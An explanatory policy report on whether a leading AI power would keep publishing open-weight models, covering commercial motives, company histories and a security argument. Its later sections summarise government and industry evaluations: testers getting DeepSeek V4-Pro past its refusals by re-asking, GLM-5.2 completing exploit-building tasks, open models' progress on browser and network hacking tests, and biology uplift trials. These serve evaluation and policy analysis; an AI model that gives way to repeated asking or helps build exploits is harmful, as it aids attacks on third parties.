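# Would a state that leads in frontier AI keep giving its best models away?

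## What it means to give a frontier model away, and who decides

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which together determine the model's output for any input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to ifeng's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026).

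The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. People use the model through an app, and other companies' software uses it through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. OpenAI offers its newest models this way, through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Other developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, usually on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Anyone may then download the model, run it and alter it.

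*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, describes release as a gradient, from models nobody outside the company can use to models anyone can download for free under various licences. Some licences restrict how a downloaded model can be used. Alibaba limited some of its 2024 Qwen models to research, for example, but released the 2025 generation on terms that allow almost any use. "Open-weight" also means less than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The weights matter most to the question of what a state gives away, because they are enough to run and modify the model.

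Most users of an open model may still reach it through an API. Shao and Graylin (2026) point out in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that most people don't own the hardware to run a model with trillions of weights, so they pay a hosting company, often one in the United States, to run it. The developer of an open model, unlike that of a closed one, does not control these servers and cannot switch them off.

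### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot regain control of the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what the maker of a closed model can do after launch: watch for misuse, screen requests automatically, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy that runs on somebody else's machine. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after they asked again a few times.

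The developer of an open model cannot count its copies. Users can run the model on any adequate hardware, so, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, no central source has the full picture of where it has gone. Users also adapt open models, and each adaptation is a separate file. In September 2025, adaptations of Chinese models made up 63% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face. A government that regrets a release can order a company or a website under its own law to take the weights down, but people abroad who already have them can keep using them. A state that wants to stop a release therefore has to act before publication.

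The same permanence is a large part of the appeal. AISI counts it as a benefit that users can run an open model privately, without sending data to its maker, and that no provider can change or discontinue it once they rely on it. A foreign ministry or a bank may value that privacy and control more than a slightly higher benchmark score.

### Who leads in December 2026

The leading models are closed and come from American companies. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon follows with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Fable 5.2 has 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The order at the top depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*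 (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. The strongest American one is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. It uses the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models from different years. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Ergo at 323. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level 177 days earlier. Kimi, the best open model, is therefore about three months behind the frontier. Since Kimi is Chinese,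 three months is also a fair estimate of the American lead over China, unless a Chinese company has a stronger model that it has not published.

This kind of figure grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, then drops. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind. The method also excludes private models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with such models, in which case the real gap is wider.

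Others have measured the gap with different tests. The research group Epoch AI collects its published estimates in *Open-weight models*. AISI compared models on hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against a company network. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, eight of them with questions hidden from the public.

| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Open models behind by |
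|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

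The last two rows affect how far the others can be trusted. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions can leak into training data. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5, then the leader, scored 58 on both versions, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) to 46. The private questions and hidden answers may not explain all of this change, because the new version also gives weight to scientific research tasks, at which Kimi is weak.

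Amazon's launch figures for Ergo show a similar split. Amazon found that Kimi beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on tasks from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon sells its own model and has a stake in Anthropic, so its in-house test is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the other evidence. The true gap is probably three months or more.

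### Three questions that people run together

"Would China keep giving its best models away?" sounds like one question. It contains at least three, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether the company wants to release its flagship, its most capable model. Companies have commercial reasons for this and change their minds. Amazon opened Ergo after several years of unimpressive closed models, as Caixin reported in *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026).

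Another question is whether the government lets the company do what it wants. When a government does nothing, the company decides, so the result may not reflect government policy. The leading American models are closed because their makers chose to keep them closed, which is little evidence of what Washington would have done if they had chosen to release them. The Chinese case is more disputed. Shao and Graylin argue that private companies there chose openness to adapt to a shortage of chips, not as part of a grand strategy. In their account, publishing the weights brought in outside researchers to improve the models and let foreign cloud companies carry much of the cost of running them. Meinhardt and colleagues give the state a larger role. They say Beijing's support was substantial, though not the only cause of success, and is not guaranteed to continue. The two accounts lead to different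 forecasts. If companies made the choice, it should change when their commercial position changes. If the state played a large part, companies could keep releasing models after the commercial reasons are gone, or stop while those reasons remain.

A state could truthfully say that its companies give away their best models and still keep its whole lead, if they release each model late enough. China's leading open model, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, was itself closed for twelve days. Willison noted on 23 October that it was available only through the API, with the weights promised by 4 November. On Raschka's figures, if Anthropic today released the weights of Claude Fable 5.1, which is about three months old, it would roughly tie for the best open model in the world. Fable 5, which is about six months old, would add little to what Ergo already offers. A model released after a year may add even less,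 since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

### What a government can do about it

Governments have several ways to influence a release, and some leave much less trace than others.

The most formal tool is export control, a law that bans sending a good or technology abroad or requires a licence to do so. People in any country can download weights from a public website, so a control that covers weights and does not exempt published material is in effect a control on open release. Licences vary in strictness. Exporters must apply even for an automatic licence, but the authority routinely grants it. Automatic licensing mainly lets officials learn who is sending what and gives them a procedure they can tighten later. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two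 closed models for a few weeks, and China has draft export rules of its own.

A security review is narrower. Officials, or testers working with them, check a model for dangerous abilities before its public release, and the company may or may not have to wait for the result. The White House has a voluntary review of this kind for certain closed frontier models, but it did not cover open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That exclusion is odd, because a company can withdraw a closed model if problems emerge after release but cannot withdraw an open one. A government can also ban models it objects to. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

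Informal instruction is the hardest to study because an official can tell a company to wait, or to hold back its largest model, without issuing a rule or order. This works best where companies depend on the government's goodwill. To outsiders, the result looks like a late release or a change of business strategy, so the absence of a published rule is poor evidence that a government has left the decision to the company.

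A state can use funding and purchasing to make publishing a model more or less worthwhile for a company, though neither can stop a determined company from publishing. It can pay for computing power on condition that the results are open, or stop paying. As a customer, it can ask for models that its ministries can run on their own machines, which favours open weights, or buy only from companies that keep their weights private.

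### No precedent, and four predictions

No state has yet held a clear lead in AI while its best models were open, at least since 2023, when the current race took shape. In AISI's hacking tests, which go back to that year, the most capable models have always been closed. *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, similarly found that open models kept catching up on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between models' answers, but never led by much. The closest case to an exception came in December 2025, when the same leaderboard listed the top Chinese models, some of them open, as tied for first with the best American ones. Meinhardt and colleagues, who report the tie, warn that developers can game such leaderboards, and a tie is not a lead. The United States has led throughout, but its best models were closed even in 2024, when Meta's Llama was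 a leading open model.

Every answer to the question is therefore an inference from companies that rose or fell in the field, from what the two governments have done so far, or from other technologies. There are four main views. The first is that companies release models for free to win users and attention when they are behind, and stop once they are ahead and can charge for access. The second is that the state will end free release whatever companies want, because a strong enough model in anyone's hands threatens both national security and political control. The third is that a leader would keep giving its models away, because the country whose models the world builds on gains influence that sales alone would not bring. The fourth is that leaders will release in tiers, opening some models or abilities while they delay, restrict or withhold the strongest.

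## The view that free release is what followers do

According to the commercial view, a company whose best model trails the leaders' loses little by giving it away, because it would earn little by selling it. Once the company has the best model, giving it away means forgoing much more revenue. If this is right, a country's companies would stop giving away their best models once they took the lead, even if their government did nothing.

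Two Chinese founders have expressed this view. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, said in March 2024 that open-sourcing a leading model "would very likely be irrational". Laggards might do it, he said, because a trailing model has no value if kept private. Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was still closed then. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, said that Chinese labs "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes both men in a survey of the possible motives.

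### What a trailing company gains

A buyer has little reason to choose the weaker of two closed models at similar prices, but a weaker model that the buyer can download, alter and run anywhere has advantages that a stronger closed one lacks. In August 2025, after Moonshot had opened its K2 model, Yang gave the example of a startup building a legal assistant, which can train a specialised version of K2 with its own tools. Larger companies do this too. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged that it based one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5, according to Fortune (2026). Such users don't necessarily pay the developer.

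Open release also brings in outside work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official open models with versions that outside developers had adapted from them, using standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official release. Their advantage was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so a company probably benefits less from outside work on a flagship with trillions of weights. Yang said that opening K2 helped Moonshot find customers but did not help it improve the base model.

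Chinese labs also learn from each other's published models, which saves them from repeating expensive work. This gives a lab more reason to want its competitors to publish than to publish anything itself, since it can use their models while keeping its own best one private.

Openness may help a lab hire, although the evidence is mostly founders' statements. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that contributing to it earned the company respect. This respect matters most to a lab that few researchers have heard of.

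A follower also gains from releasing its model openly because this lowers the prices its rivals can charge. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of renting the chips. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). The pressure on prices has continued. Shao and Graylin write that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60% less per task than the similarly capable GPT-5.6 Luna, even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%. When prices fall, a company with few paying customers loses little revenue, while the leader has less money to train its next model.

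### Whether scarce chips explain it

American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Training a model occupies a fixed set of chips for some weeks or months, but the number needed to serve it grows with the number of users. A company may therefore be able to train a strong model but not to serve everyone who wants it. Shao and Graylin attribute Chinese companies' open releases to this shortage, since cloud companies abroad can serve a published model.

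Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is a good example. Scientific American reported that Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which other companies could host the model.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject scarcity as the main motive. They cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies and note that older chips can serve most models well enough. They also argue that scarcity would lead companies with few chips to open their models and companies with many to keep theirs closed. They think the opposite happened, since Alibaba, which has the largest cloud business in China, published the most models, and Meta published Llama without facing any export controls. But for much of the past year Alibaba kept its largest models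 closed and published smaller ones, which weakens the example because a company with plenty of chips would do the same if scarcity were the motive. Moonshot's halt to subscriptions also shows that one company can run short while others have spare capacity.

Jin and colleagues looked for an effect of the chip controls on software developers by counting forks (copies that developers make of a software project in order to change it) before and after major US policy events. Forks of Chinese projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference fits the idea that the controls made open models more attractive in China, but it is a correlation. It also concerns the people who use open software, while the decision to publish a flagship model is made by a handful of companies.

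A shortage of chips probably mattered to Moonshot's decision to publish its models, and much less to Alibaba's. A company influenced by the shortage would have less reason to publish once it could get enough chips, even if its models were no closer to the lead.

### What a leader gives up

The leader can charge more than anyone else, and would lose much of this premium if it published its model's weights. In Taboga's comparison of July 2026 prices, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 cost $15, and GLM-5.2, the best open model before K3, cost $4.40. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, other companies could have sold access to the same model for little more than the cost of running it.

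Customers have paid a premium for closed models even when those models were only slightly better. Taboga cites figures from MIT's Sloan School for OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there, at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models averaged $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance.

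Part of that money pays for things other than the model. Taboga lists the software that runs the model as a coding agent, connections to search and databases, fast and reliable servers, and a contract with a company that the customer can sue. A leader that published its weights would keep all of these. It would lose the extra money that customers pay because nobody else can offer the model, and it would give its rivals a model to study and build on.

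### When closing pays: an illustrative example

A simple calculation shows how a lead changes the choice. The figures are invented. Suppose that a closed release earns r a month for the ℓ months before rivals match the model, and that an open release is worth e in total. The value of e covers all the gains described above, including fees from customers who pay the developer to host its open model. The company does better by closing when

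r × ℓ > e

If r = $50 million and e = $200 million, a company switches from publishing to closing when its lead reaches four months. A company with a three-month lead would earn $150 million by closing, so it should publish, but one with a six-month lead would earn $300 million and should close.

A longer lead raises ℓ directly. It usually raises r too, since customers will pay more for a model that is six months ahead of the alternatives than for one that is two weeks ahead. If r grows in proportion to the lead, doubling the lead quadruples what the company earns by closing:

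| Lead | Closing earns, if r stays at $50 million | Closing earns, if r is $12.5 million for each month of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $100 million | $50 million |
| 4 months | $200 million | $200 million |
| 8 months | $400 million | $800 million |

The effect of a lead on e is harder to predict. A lead lowers e because the leader has no stronger rival to undercut and already has the world's attention, but it also raises e because developers prefer to build on the best model. For a company that rents out computers, e also includes what people pay to run the free model on its cloud. If e grew as fast as r × ℓ, the company would never switch away from free release.

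Companies can also keep a model closed for a while and publish it later. If a late release would still bring in $120 million of the $200 million, waiting costs only $80 million, which the company earns back after 1.6 months. A delay therefore makes sense at a much shorter lead than permanent closure does.

The real value of r varies greatly between companies. According to a report that Taboga cites, Moonshot's revenue in June 2026 was running at about $300 million a year, or $25 million a month. Even if closing its models had doubled that, Moonshot, which was behind, would have needed an eight-month lead to make up for losing $200 million of benefits from openness.

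The lead that matters here is one company's lead over every rival, including domestic ones. A country could be a year ahead while its best five companies were a few weeks apart. Each would then have a small lead ℓ and a commercial reason to publish. China has been a crowded market of this kind. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, the country's internet regulator had registered 820 language models by early 2026. They expect the pressure to publish to weaken as the market shrinks to a few large companies.

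The formula leaves out most of what a government would consider. A government collects only a share of r, through taxes. It has to worry that foreign armies and criminals will use a published model, and it may value influence abroad far more than a company would. It also cares how one domestic company's free model affects another's sales. Any money it pays for open models raises e.

### OpenAI and Meta

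OpenAI's history fits the commercial view best. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. It published that version in November, after outsiders had released models of similar size. GPT-3 had no close rival when it appeared in June 2020, and OpenAI offered it only through an API. The company said that sales would help pay for research, that few others could afford to run such a large model, and that an API made misuse easier to stop. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was also closed, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for revealing almost nothing about how it had built the model.

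OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. By then DeepSeek had released R1, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The new models, called gpt-oss, were small enough to run on modest hardware, and OpenAI kept its flagship models closed. Taboga compares this to the 1990s, when software companies responded to free software by supplying some of it themselves and earning money from what they sold alongside it. We can't tell from OpenAI's record which motive mattered most, because profit and safety both favoured closing GPT-3 and GPT-4.

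Meta's record fits this view less neatly. It launched Llama in February 2023, and the models gave it influence over what other developers built, while its rivals earned more by selling access (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that giving Llama away did not undercut the company's revenue, because Meta did not make its living by selling access to models. In the formula, this means r was close to zero, so Meta might have published a leading model as readily as a trailing one.

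Meta was behind when it released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026, so if trailing companies open their models, it should have opened this one. It kept the model closed, which The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) called a break from Llama. *Life After Llama* notes that Muse Spark led on some health and multimodal tests, which combine text with images or other media, but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out tasks in many steps. Fortune (2026) reported that in July its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed the Anthropic and OpenAI flagships on a coding leaderboard.

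Meta changed course again four months after closing Muse Spark. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that can run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg's stated reason was political. He warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Nolan suggests that Meta may also have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'. On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open model to date (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The return to openness fits the commercial view well. The earlier closure suggests that a company may close a model because it hopes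 to catch up by selling it.

### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba has published more models than almost anyone, including more than 100 from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. But it has usually kept its largest models, called Max, closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Qwen3.7-Max as closed, like Alibaba's other top models since late 2025.

On 19 July 2026 Alibaba said it would open the next version. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a commentary from an Australian security think tank, attributes the decision to President Xi Jinping, who had just praised openness in a speech in Shanghai. But Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 three days earlier, and Alibaba had a commercial reason to respond because it had lost the top place among Chinese developers. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as an answer to K3, and reports that Alibaba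 unveiled the model on 2 August and published its weights within a week. It was the first Max model that anyone could download.

Alibaba's next Max model, Qwen4-Max, was closed again. The company launched it on 16 November through its own cloud and apps, and said that smaller models in the series would be open (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model that had been open.

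Alibaba closed its flagship, Qwen4-Max, when the model was competitive with the best but did not lead. The commercial view predicts that a developer will close its models as it nears the top, and this case fits that prediction less well than it first appears to. Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding, but its own published results are more mixed. The model came first on four of the 16 tests, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). On DeepSWE it scored 75.7, against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

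Alibaba did not charge a leader's price either. Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Moonshot charged for K3. Alibaba may care more about where people run the model, since everyone who wants Qwen4-Max has to use Alibaba's services. But its chairman, Joe Tsai, had earlier argued that a company with a cloud business gains from releasing free models because they create demand for computing, while companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, which Kotasthane and colleagues attribute in significant part to developers building on free Qwen models. Even so, Alibaba closed its flagship nine months after Tsai made this argument at a summit in Dubai, so having a cloud business evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its best models open.

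### Companies that fit only partly

DeepSeek and Moonshot kept publishing their best models as they became more competitive. DeepSeek's R1 was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning, and the company has opened later flagships too. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang ran, paid for DeepSeek's early work, so the company had less need to earn from its models, which may partly explain why it published them. Liang also doubted that keeping them closed would have gained it much. He said in 2024 that closed source gave only temporary protection and noted that it had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. If ℓ is always short, a company gives up little by publishing, even when it leads.

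Moonshot's early behavior fits the commercial view. It lost momentum when DeepSeek became famous, started opening its models, and recovered with K2 in July 2025 (The Wire China, 2025). Its later releases are harder for that view to explain. In July 2026, K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index and topped a coding leaderboard ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, according to *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means* (Coutures, Drew and Holmes). Moonshot still promised to release K3's weights, and later opened K3.1 Pro as well. By then it was the leading Chinese developer on many tests, but it remained about three months behind the closed frontier. Yang's 2024 remark was about a company with the leading model, so Moonshot has not yet faced the choice he described.

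Moonshot technicians told a writer for The Strategist in May 2026 that the company's research team favoured openness because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. A larger lead would strengthen the marketing team's case. Outside shareholders might strengthen it too, and after K3's release Moonshot was reportedly planning to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion.

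Mistral, a French developer, won attention in 2023 by publishing small models that anyone could use. In February 2024 it kept its flagship, Mistral Large, closed and sold access to it, partly through Microsoft's cloud, although the model was weaker than GPT-4. It released the weights of Large 2 that July for research only, then released Large 3's weights in December 2025 on terms that also allowed commercial use. Mistral was behind the frontier throughout, so being behind can't explain why it closed Mistral Large and opened Large 3.

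Being behind doesn't explain why Amazon opened Ergo when it did, in December 2026, because Amazon was also behind while it kept its models closed. The release cost it little, since few customers had been choosing its models over Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and it can charge for running Ergo on its cloud. But the same was true of opening a model a year or two earlier. Something else must account for the timing, perhaps the success of the Chinese open models or the fact that Amazon finally had a model worth publishing.

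Every company covered here that released its best model openly trailed the best closed models at the time, or at most matched them on some tests. This supports the claim that openness is a follower's strategy. It is weaker evidence of what a Chinese company would do after taking the lead, because no company with a reputation for openness has yet taken it. Being behind is also a poor predictor of openness, since Meta, Mistral, Amazon and Alibaba all kept flagship models closed while they trailed. How a company makes its money explains some of these choices better than its rank does. A startup that depends on selling access to its models has the most to gain from closing them once it leads, while a company with a cloud or advertising business can afford to give its models away for longer.

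### Whether open release destroys closed models' revenue

The commercial view assumes that free models take money from companies that sell theirs. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, tested a version of this by comparing how share prices moved around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. For each release, he chose a window of a few days based on when market commentators saw a reaction, and measured the change from the first day's close to the last day's. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so he used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and tied to the companies' expected stock market value.

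| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors concluded that AI companies might need fewer chips than expected, so Nvidia fell most. K3 was expensive, and two other Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost the most. Until then Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had made the best open model. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI models, lost little. Taboga concludes that a strong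 new model mainly hurts companies that sell models and little else.

These figures can't show what the releases caused, as Taboga acknowledges. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip makers while the conflict between the United States and Iran escalated. The futures may be thinly traded. The K3 figures are also weak evidence about openness itself, because the window closed before Moonshot had published the weights. Investors knew the weights were coming, but they might have sold Zhipu's shares just as fast if a strong closed rival had appeared.

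Usage data give a better idea of the longer-term effect. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Free models took most of the growth without shrinking the closed models' business, though revenue must have grown more slowly than traffic wherever prices fell, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most.

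This weakens one motive for openness, because publishing a model is an unreliable way to ruin a stronger American rival. The companies most clearly hurt by K3's release were Chinese. Moonshot had no reason to mind that, but a government that wanted several strong AI companies might.

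## The view that security and political control will end it

The security view, unlike the commercial view, holds that a government will take the release decision away from companies once a model could do enough damage in the wrong hands. The government's reason to step in depends on the model's capability, not its rank, so a country with the world's third-best model would have the same reason to stop a release as the country with the best.

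### The argument

The argument rests on four claims about some future model:

1. The model gives an attacker substantial help with something very destructive, such as shutting down a power grid or making a biological weapon.
2. Nobody can recall the model once its developer has published the weights.
3. Determined users can remove any safeguards that the developer trained into it.
4. Some of them will use it against the state that allowed the release, and the harm to that state will outweigh what it gains from openness.

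A government that believed all four would block the release. Few people dispute that publication is permanent. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help after release, but only at certain chokepoints. Chinese scholars also worry about permanence. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised it in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by a division of China's highest court, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

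The evidence on safeguards also supports the argument. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined one Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). CAISI left the model's safeguards in place for these tests, and it treats the results as a lower bound on misuse because people who have the weights can remove the refusals.

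A developer could instead try to leave the model without dangerous knowledge, so that users have nothing to unlock. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment with "unlearning", which removes knowledge after training. The model scored lower on a test of hazardous knowledge and mostly kept its general abilities. The reviewers warn that a lower score doesn't prove that the dangerous ability has gone. Moonshot has since tried to withhold some hacking skills from K3.1 Pro, which will test the approach on a larger scale.

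### What open models can do in hacking tests

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published its weights. The first of the two main tests in their report (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) used 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and gave credit for each milestone on the way to taking over the browser. K3 reached 32% of the milestones, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, reached 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

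The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, badly defended company by itself if somebody directed it and got it into the network first. Real networks are harder to attack, since this one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that the designers had deliberately built.

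The security company Irregular reached a similar result in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models on long attacks, but it produced no verified solution on the hardest set of problems.

K3 was therefore well short of the frontier in July, but the comparison understates the effect of publishing it. The testers had switched off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers can't do that, whereas anyone who downloaded K3 got the same model the testers used. Such models were also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with older Claude models.

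### What they can do in biology

The biological evidence is harder to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the American company Reflection AI, compares 13 open models, including Beam, which the company was about to publish. On 107 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, human experts scored 21.1%, while GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Beam 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%. On another 100 questions, about work with dangerous human pathogens, every model scored at least 48%. A score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert, even though the experts answered only questions in their own areas.

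Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, and a specialist graded the plans. Seventeen people scored zero. One person using K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of the K3 group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

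That conclusion is stronger than the trial can support. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model added to what people could have found themselves. Twenty people are also too few to measure how often a rare success happens, and a government would worry more about the one person who did well than the 17 who got nowhere. Reflection also had an interest in a reassuring answer. But nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, where skill and equipment matter, so even the best plan might have failed.

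Reflection put 398 high-risk biology requests to each of 13 open models, and ten of them refused 35.9% or less. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

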